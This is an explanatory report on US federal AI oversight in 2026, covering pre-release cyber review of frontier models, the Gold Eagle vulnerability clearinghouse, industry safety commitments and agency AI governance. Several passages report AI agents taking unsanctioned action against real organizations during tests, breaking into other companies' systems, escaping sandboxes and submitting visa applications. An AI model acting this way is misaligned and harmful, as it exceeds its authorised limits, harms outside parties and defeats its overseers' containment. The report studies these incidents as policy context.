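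The Associated Press and Transformer give different ratios of the British budget to the Center's because only Transformer counted a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for the Center, which also got a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that finances improvements to agencies' technology. The Center is spreading the loan over two years, and Transformer counted half of it as money for this year, for a total of $15 million. A British budget of about $85 million would fit both ratios, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

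The Center has about $15 million to spend this year, of which $10 million comes from its regular appropriation and the rest from a two-year loan. Because the loan will run out, managers can more easily use it to buy computing time than to hire permanent staff.

Transformer reported that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the Center, but that the Center's small team is widely thought to include some of the best technical talent in Washington. Christiano was still its head of AI safety in July 2026. The Center has had more trouble keeping a director, and had only an acting one in November. Bills before Congress would raise its budget.

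### Has the UK institute achieved more?

Like the Commerce Department center, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, cannot order developers to do anything. Transformer argued that UK AISI has nonetheless found more problems in frontier models than the US center has, and that it has more influence in its own government.

For the first claim, Transformer cited the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the Center found. This supports the claim, since the developers had no obvious reason to favor the UK institute. But a system card contains only what a company chooses to publish, and the Center does some of its work in classified settings. The Center can also find serious problems, as it did with ChatGPT Agent.

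The Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes extensive research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. These totals are not comparable, because one evaluation might be a week of benchmark runs and another might be months of work on a single model. The UK institute has more publicly credited findings from 2026, but it is impossible to tell from public documents whether it has found more overall.

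The claim about influence is stronger. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* confirms that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The institute also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. When the US administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, the American Center seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the Center's evaluations appear to have had little effect on it.

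The UK institute has also attracted more attention abroad. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, it published an evaluation of Mythos within a week and warned that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said afterward that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A tester without legal powers depends on people listening to it, and prompt public reports help it get their attention.

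This influence is limited because most of the leading developers are American, and Britain could not have imposed the controls that Washington put on Mythos and Fable. The institute relies on the companies' cooperation as much as the Center does. UK AISI described its access to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere as part of wider memoranda between those companies and the British government. Neither body can compel a developer, so legal power does not explain the gap between them. More likely explanations are money, staff and direct access to the head of government. A President could grant that access without Congress.

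More testing also brings more risk. UK AISI reported that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. A small center that expands quickly would need to pay for containment as well as more tests.

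## Government review of cyber-capable models before release

The Commerce Department center's agreements with developers cover several kinds of risk. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second voluntary arrangement for government access to the companies' unreleased models, covering only cyber capabilities, and put security agencies in charge of it. Officials had reportedly argued for months, with national security worries about AI-assisted hacking on one side, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. There are traces of that argument in the order's opening section, in which Trump refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", then added that advanced AI raises new national security considerations.

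In section 2, which covers cyber defense, Trump gave the Defense Department, which he calls the Department of War, 30 days to prioritize defending its own systems. CISA also had 30 days to issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow, and to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-based defensive tools. OMB had to look for existing grant money for AI that detects software flaws. Section 2 also provides for a clearinghouse where government and industry can share the flaws they find. Section 3 covers the review of models, which the agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design.

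### Which agencies lead

The Secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security, and the Treasury share the lead on section 3. Defense acts through the NSA and Homeland Security through CISA. Treasury, which is named without a sub-agency, is the government's main contact with banks on cybersecurity.

| Office | Designing the benchmark and framework | Deciding what counts as a covered model | Clearinghouse |
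|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Shares the lead | No named role | Leads |
| NSA | Shares the lead | Decides | Consulted |
| CISA | Shares the lead | Consulted | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted | No named role |
| NIST, for the Secretary of Commerce | Consulted | No named role | No named role |

Commerce has the weakest position in the table. The lead agencies must consult NIST when they design the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it before deciding which models qualify. Trump did not mention the Center, although it had tested more models than any other civilian office. The Center could still do some of the testing, because the lead agencies may bring in others "as appropriate". Its May 2026 agreements already allow classified work.

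### One model's path through the review

The review process starts only if a developer asks. Trump called for a framework through which developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development qualifies. He gave the agencies no way to open a review themselves, and a developer that never asks breaks no rule.

If it does ask, the government runs the model through a classified benchmark of its "advanced cyber capabilities". The public does not know the tasks or the passing score. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, noted that it was also unclear which organizations would do the technical work and with what resources. Secrecy is useful because a classified benchmark could include unrepaired flaws or techniques that the NSA has watched foreign hackers use, while a public test like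 ExploitBench has to rely on flaws already repaired.

The NSA's director then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold. The wording is a little loose, because "such a determination" follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take the phrase to cover decisions about individual models too. That reading is more workable, since somebody has to apply the threshold. Under either reading, the label puts no legal duty on the developer.

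The developer of a covered model can next give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. In this example, access would start on January 30 at the earliest. A developer that offered only five days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the partners receive the model, which is earlier than some news reports suggested and may be well before the public gets it. Trump set no further waiting period between partner access and public release.

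In return, the government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security against hackers and insiders, protection of intellectual property, and limits on use. The limits on use may matter most, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and a model that is good at finding flaws would help it do both. The government also wants to use the products it is reviewing. On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their staff.

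Thirty days may not be enough for a firm answer. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the institute, noted that outside evaluators have struggled to reach conclusions in the short periods that companies gave them. He wanted the agencies to use the whole window and the framework to spell out how a company should act on the findings before passing the model on. The order contains no such expectation, so a developer can receive a worrying result and still give the model to its partners days later.

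Finally, the developer and the government choose the partners together. They are likely to choose companies that run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software, since the purpose is to give defenders a head start. Access alone may not help the weakest defenders much. Jam Kraprayoon, also at the institute, argued that a powerful model on its own will not make a hospital with a small security team safer, and that the hospital needs tools that fit its work and people to install them.

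Trump did not say who prevails if the two sides disagree about a partner, but an episode in late June suggests that the government might. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, and officials approved each partner's access individually, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This arrangement was improvised because the framework did not exist yet, but it gave officials much more control than the order's word "collaborate" suggests.

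### The clause against licensing

Trump ended section 3 by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued the same day, repeats this and contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

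The clause stops officials from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, then relaxed the order some weeks later. The clause did not apply to the order because the department was not relying on section 3.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

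AI models have made it much easier to find flaws in software, but the people who repair software have not sped up to match. Open-source code makes this worse because many commercial products contain it and few of their makers record where. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, and CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected systems. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cites this case as an example of what the government now wants to handle faster.

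Trump told the Treasury Secretary to form the clearinghouse by July 2, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle and described it as already at work. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* has the fullest account of how officials expect it to operate:

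- Participants divide up the scanning, so that several companies do not pay to search the same code.
- AI models look for flaws. Officials said these would include closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Outsiders can report flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to build.
- Engineers from government and industry confirm that each flaw is real, rank it by urgency and work on a repair.
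- The clearinghouse sends the details and the patches to organizations that run the software.

In July its administrators were still building the system for the last of these steps. They have to be careful with it because a leaked list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

Gold Eagle can't require anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate, and says the administration had not named the agency in charge of daily operations. CyberScoop and The Record reported that Treasury runs it, which fits the order. The law firm Mayer Brown listed other open questions in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). It was unclear which companies would take part, how they would choose the software to test, and whether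 software makers would commit to writing patches or infrastructure operators to installing them. It was also unclear whether a software company that learned of a flaw through the program could warn its customers, most of whom might be outside it.

There is little public evidence of results so far. The White House's launch announcement (2026) said that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws but gave no count of flaws found or repaired. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That more modest benefit seems plausible, because a small utility facing hundreds of reported flaws could use a reliable ranking even if Gold Eagle never finds a new flaw itself.

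The program also began with a weak legal and financial basis. A senior official told reporters that it depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information. The act was due to expire in September 2026, and the official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed it. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

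### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the model-review framework by the August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The White House also declined to release the framework itself, although it is unclassified, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

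On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to go through the framework with the National Cyber Director's office. Attending the briefing did not commit a company to submit a model, and the White House has published no list of participants in the review, although these companies are often described as taking part. Some people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another one to settle details, so the framework may not have been final, despite being described as "finalized".

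Two people familiar with the meeting told reporters that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models. The order does not require this exception. The exception is awkward because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once thousands of people have copied its weights, while a company can withdraw a closed one. However, the open-weight models that the Center has tested trail the best closed ones, so the government should see most new capabilities first in closed models. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer.

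It was also unclear whom a company should contact. 高 reported that no single department or official had full responsibility, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together. Lutnick's involvement suggests that Commerce has had a larger role in practice than the order gave it.

CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework by September 10. A coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked for its release. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large companies because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

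### The accord of September 29

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The June order hardly addresses harm that models cause while their developers are still testing them, since Section 3 is mainly about what people might do with a model after its release.

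Trump responded with another voluntary arrangement. On September 29, after meeting with him, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign. The accord is separate from the order Trump signed the same day to rename AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

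The signers promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends). They also promised to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. Outside assessors are to audit these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal reports on progress. Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

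The companies do the monitoring themselves and report to their own boards. Audits could still help, because they can give a safety team leverage over colleagues who want to ship a product. The accord's value depends on details that have not been settled publicly, such as who picks the auditors and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings. Trump sounded unconvinced that outsiders could do the job, telling reporters it was "very hard" for somebody to come in and "get into these models". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

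Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that break public promises to consumers. Less than a week later, he gave the FTC's chairman a leading role in the new Super Intelligence Force alongside Clayton (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). CISA was not part of the force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*), and it was still absent in November. The omission is odd because Trump had made CISA one of the three lead agencies for model review in June. Experts said CISA's absence could make it harder for the force to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

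### Arguments over a voluntary, classified process

Supporters can point out that the agencies designed a framework in two months, while Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation. They can also argue that companies share more when they do not fear a penalty and are promised confidentiality. A company might tell a trusted partner about a new problem that a regulator with subpoena power would not know to ask about. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed the order partly on these grounds, as a first step toward institutions that could later address risks beyond hacking.

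Critics reply that it is easy to get cooperation from companies that already intended to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The process could also discourage participation, because companies that take part may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and internal tests that they could avoid by staying out.

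Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that companies can decline to take part. She described the arrangement to Yicai as "soft compliance", in which a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June supports her view. If she is right, the gap in coverage is smaller than the text of the order implies, at least for the largest American developers. But companies would then face pressure without published criteria, a settled procedure or a clear way to contest it. Five Democratic senators raised similar concerns before the August meeting, asking the White House for the standards it uses to judge models and its grounds for restricting Anthropic's.

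There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer could tune a model to score just below a published threshold, and attackers could learn from published test tasks. These reasons do not apply to the framework, which is unclassified. The White House could release the procedure, the deadlines and the terms of access without revealing any flaws. It could also publish some results, as the Center and its British counterpart did for Kimi K3.

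Secrecy also carries a risk. The Congressional Research Service noted that federal systems would hold sensitive details about models along with data on cyber threats, which would make them an attractive target. The order requires protection against hackers and insiders, but how well that works will depend on the agencies' own security.

Focusing only on cyber is easier to defend as a starting point than as a permanent limit. Models have most clearly become dangerous in hacking, and tests are most developed there. The Center's voluntary agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons, but there is no equivalent of the NSA director's decision for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Bearman wanted the definition of a covered model to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the ability to automate AI research.

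His colleague Joe O'Brien pointed to another gap. Developers use their most capable models internally, often long before release, and may never release some of them. A developer could ask the government to assess such a model, since the order covers models "under development". But the 30-day period counts back from a planned release to partners, so it can't be set for a model with no planned release. The summer's incidents, in which agents escaped during testing, make this gap look more serious than it did in June.

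Bearman also objected that section 3 has no role for independent evaluators, and doubted that government testers could keep up with new models. Few outsiders have the clearances to see a classified benchmark, but they could run their own tests without it under common rules for access to models. The September accord partly addresses this objection by promising outside audits, but these cover a company's internal controls and need not measure what a model can do.

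In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to go further. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that they wanted mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing. They also wanted agencies to test more rigorously for sandbox evasion, in which a model escapes the closed environment where its developer is testing it.

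## Councils, advisory boards and agency AI officers

Most federal AI bodies coordinate departments, collect advice, or control how agencies use AI in their own work, such as ranking benefit claims or checking travelers' faces. They do not work directly with frontier models. Almost all of them can only advise. The exception is each agency's chief AI officer, who applies binding rules to the agency's own uses of AI.

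| Body | Who sits on it | What it produces | Whom that binds | Still exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI Council | Most of the cabinet and senior White House staff | Coordination of tasks under Executive Order 14110 | Nobody | No |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Company heads, researchers, civil rights leaders, officials | One voluntary framework | Nobody | No |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Specialists from security, energy and health agencies | Joint tests and test methods | Nobody | Yes |
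| Chief AI officers | One official in each agency | Inventories, risk decisions, waivers | Their own agency | Yes |
| Chief AI Officers Council | Those officers, with OMB in the chair | Shared advice and practices | Nobody | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | Four senior officials lead it | Dates for a voluntary accord, a reporting system | Nobody | Yes |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Mostly people from outside government | Reports to the President | Nobody | Yes |

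### The White House AI Council

Biden created the White House AI Council in Executive Order 14110 to keep the order's tasks on schedule. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, chaired it. Its more than two dozen members included most of the cabinet, the directors of OMB and the National Science Foundation, and the President's national security and economic advisers.

The council had no rules to enforce or grants to give out, and most of its influence came from Reed's position. Many of the tasks needed several departments to agree. Because a deputy chief of staff can take a dispute to the President, the departments had a reason to settle disputes themselves.

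In October 2024 the White House reported that agencies had finished on time all of the more than 100 tasks due in the order's first year. A month earlier, GAO had found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it checked. This is a good record for an executive order, but most of the tasks called for a document, a plan or an appointment, which an agency can complete without making any AI system safer.

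The council ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A board of chief executives at Homeland Security

In April 2024, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members to the AI Safety and Security Board. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, which run infrastructure. The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and several civil rights leaders were also members. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, and neither Meta nor X was represented.

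The board was exempt from open-meeting rules under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act. This made it easier for an airline or an oil company to discuss its weak points, but harder for the public to see whether AI executives were shaping advice about their own products.

The board's main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which the department published on November 14, 2024. It divides the work of keeping AI safe in power grids, water systems and similar services among five groups: cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. Under the framework, for example, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators should keep people in charge of decisions with serious consequences. The framework was voluntary, though a water utility could have cited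 it when negotiating with a software supplier.

The framework came out nine days after Trump won the presidential election. On January 20, 2025, he revoked Biden's order, and the acting Secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. Huffman's action, more than the revocation, probably ended the board. The Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary form such committees, so a Secretary who wanted the board could have kept it without the order, just as the Commerce Department kept the Safety Institute.

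### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Safety Institute founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 and became its chair. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health.

The task force exists because no agency has all the knowledge needed to test AI models for weapons risks. NIST evaluators can run a model through thousands of questions but may not know which answers would help someone build a weapon. Scientists at nuclear laboratories would know, but they usually have no access to developers' unreleased models. The task force lets them design tests together, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, infrastructure and conventional military uses.

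The task force's members are all federal staff, so the rules on outside advisory committees do not apply to it. Developers do not have to act on its findings. NIST was still describing its work in May 2026. The task force may have outlived the Homeland Security board because it cost little, because Executive Order 14110 had not created it, or because it dealt with national security, which the new administration wanted the Center to concentrate on. Few of its results are public, so the quality of its work is hard to judge.

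### Chief AI officers: how an order becomes an agency's duty

Executive Order 14110 opened with eight principles, one of which was to manage the risks from the government's own use of AI. This principle was too general for agencies to act on, so Biden gave OMB 150 days to write detailed instructions. OMB issued them on the last day, March 28, 2024, in a memorandum called *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10).

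OMB gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The 24 largest agencies had to choose a senior executive and set up an AI governance board under their deputy secretary. Many agencies gave the title to someone who already ran their technology or data. These officers knew the systems, but AI oversight was often only a part-time duty for them.

The memorandum rests on statute as well as the President's authority over his staff. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Those statutes define "agency" more broadly than Biden's order did, so OMB could apply its memorandum to independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden's order had left out.

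Take a benefits agency that wants to use a model to sort disability claims. Under the current rules, which OMB issued in 2025, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The office that wants the model reports it, and the agency adds it to an inventory that it updates every year and makes public, with some exceptions.
2. The agency decides whether the use is "high-impact". The test is whether the model's output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.
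3. If it is, staff must test the model before using it, write an assessment of its likely effects, train the people who work with it, and monitor it afterward. A person must be able to step in, and claimants must have a way to appeal.
4. If the agency can't meet one of these minimum practices, the chief AI officer can waive it for that system. The officer must explain in writing why meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.
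5. If the system meets neither the practices nor the terms of a waiver, the agency must stop using it.

The second step is the weakest. A caseworker may sign every decision and still accept the model's ranking nearly every time. The agency, which decides whether the minimum practices apply to its own system, could then argue that they don't because the caseworker's judgment is the principal basis. A claimant can't sue to enforce the memorandum but could still challenge the denial under ordinary benefits law.

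#### What changed between 2024 and 2025

On April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB kept a surprising amount of the earlier memorandum, given how sharply Trump had criticized Biden's order.

| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden, March 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, April 2025) |
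|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Required |
| Riskier uses | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight | Required | Required |
| Checks for discrimination | Required for rights-impacting uses | No separate requirement |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required for rights-impacting uses where practicable | Not required |
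| Appeals | Required for rights-impacting uses where practicable | Required for high-impact uses where appropriate |
| Waivers by the chief AI officer | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

People whom a system treats unfairly as a group lose the most from the revision. An agency must still test a model's performance and consider its effects, so it may well discover that a model wrongly rejects more claims from older applicants. But OMB no longer tells it to look for that pattern specifically. The 2025 memorandum also does not require agencies to offer a human alternative, such as letting an airport traveler who distrusts face scans ask an officer to check a passport by eye. Agencies may still offer that choice.

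OMB now also wants the officers to be "change agents and AI advocates", and it gave the largest agencies 180 days to publish strategies for removing obstacles to AI use. The same official must therefore promote AI use in the agency and decide when a safeguard can be waived. Combining the roles could help, because an officer whom program staff see only as an obstacle may never hear about their projects. But an officer judged on how much AI the agency adopts has a reason to interpret "high-impact" narrowly. Under the memorandum, it falls to OMB and the agency's own governance board to notice if that happens.

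OMB also chairs the Chief AI Officers Council, where the officers compare policies, contracts and tools. The council can't overrule a member. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for making the council the main place where agencies coordinate their adoption of AI. A separate OMB memorandum sets rules on what vendors must promise when they sell AI to the government.

#### What the inventories reveal about compliance

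In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in their early inventories, but that only five had provided complete information on every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors.

Later inventories are longer and probably better. The government-wide inventory for 2024 lists a little over 2,100 uses, of which agencies classed about 350 as affecting rights or safety. Part of the growth came from clearer instructions, so it overstates how fast agencies adopted AI. GAO's July 2025 review of 11 agencies nevertheless found a sharp rise in generative AI uses, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The agencies' total AI uses almost doubled over the same period, from 571 to 1,110.

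Agencies were supposed to have minimum safeguards in place for risky AI systems by December 1, 2024 or stop using them. OMB granted extensions of up to a year for roughly 200 uses, more than half of those the agencies had classed as risky. Before the extensions ran out, the new memorandum set a new deadline of April 2026. An agency could therefore have kept a risky system running for 16 months past the original deadline without completing either set of safeguards.

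Many of the systems given extensions were in use before the rules were written, and switching off a working medical tool because its paperwork is incomplete could hurt patients, so an extension does not prove that a system is dangerous. The numbers suggest, however, that the threat to shut down noncompliant systems had little effect in its first year. They do not show how agencies handled the April 2026 deadline, which came with different categories and requirements.

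### The President's AI adviser

Presidents have also given one person in the White House responsibility for AI. Ben Buchanan was special adviser on AI under Biden. At the start of Trump's second term, the investor David Sacks became Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Trump named him in Executive Order 14179 as one of the three authors of the action plan. Sacks was a special government employee, a category for people who work no more than 130 days in a year.

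No statute creates the adviser's post, and the appointment does not require Senate confirmation. The adviser can call meetings, draft orders and advise the President, but cannot sign a regulation. The adviser's influence depends almost entirely on how often the President listens.

In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became the White House's AI "czar" and took charge of broad domestic discussions on technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton had led the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knew how a regulator deals with companies reluctant to disclose problems.

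Clayton's two jobs are related in some ways. The director coordinates the intelligence agencies, which know what foreign hackers can do with AI, and one of those agencies, the NSA, decides which models count as covered frontier models. But the director's statutory powers concern intelligence and give him no control over an American company's product, so on domestic AI policy Clayton has the same tools Sacks had. His appointment is also awkward for public trust, since consumers and religious groups may hesitate to bring complaints about AI to the head of the country's spy agencies.

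### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4, 2026. The Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three officials alongside Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

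Vance and Bessent are not on that list, though the Washington Examiner counted them as members. Neither appears to be running the Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by December Clayton was chairing it, with Ferguson, Michael and Kupor as vice chairs.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its work. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. In November, the White House told the Associated Press, in a statement carried by ABC News, that Trump had formally established the Force. But neither an executive order founding it nor the text of its charter has appeared in news coverage, so its budget, its staff and what happens to it after the 120 days end remain unclear.

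*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. An executive order could not have supplied that authority, so the absence of an order makes little difference. The missing charter is a bigger problem, because companies and the public can't check what the Force is supposed to deliver.

#### Its first two months

Clayton said in an interview that the Force set up protocols, a study of risks and several committees at the October meeting, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Clayton and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, are to run a working group on the September accord. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not take up new laws or rules, according to a White House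 account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Companies had reason to take the warning seriously, because Michael's department buys AI and Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. But the Force had no penalties of its own, so any punishment would have to come from one of those agencies under its own laws.

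On December 3 the Force met the six companies that had signed the accord, and they agreed on deadlines for commitments that had none. SpaceX took part as the owner of xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By the same day, the companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee review their compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

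The dates make the accord easier to check. On January 1, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit that takes years. The board review is only an aim, and if it happens on schedule, it will come less than two weeks before the Force's 120 days run out, leaving little time to act on a bad result.

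### The science advisers' report on AI risk

The Force also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes PCAST as a group of leading figures in science and technology who advise the President on American leadership in those fields. Presidents of both parties have had such councils. Trump established the current one in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177.

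According to Gold, the report will evaluate risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both civilian and military or harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

The first area overlaps with the June 2026 order on cyber-capable models, while the other two go beyond it. A report can't fill the gaps in that order, but it could give Trump a reason to extend the review. The White House has not announced when the report is due or whether it will be released.

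In 2024, PCAST under President Biden produced a report on AI in scientific research. GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* quotes one of its members, the mathematician Terence Tao, who wanted scientists to use AI alongside their own work, with a person checking its output for bias and errors. He also wanted more researchers to have access to AI infrastructure. These recommendations were about how to use a promising tool. The new report has a harder subject, because PCAST may have to criticize the companies that build the most capable models.

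The first members Trump appointed to the council, in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies both signed the September accord. They understand the technology and can see things an outside scientist can't. But they have an interest in what the report concludes about accountability, and nobody has said publicly whether they will help write that part.

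## Research programs set up by executive order

A President has more room to act on research than on regulation, because the government already owns laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data. The President can use an executive order to put one agency in charge of a program and direct others to cooperate, pool computers and data held by separate agencies, steer existing grants toward AI, and set deadlines. These steps don't force private companies to do anything, so they rarely raise the legal questions that ordering a company to hold back a model would.

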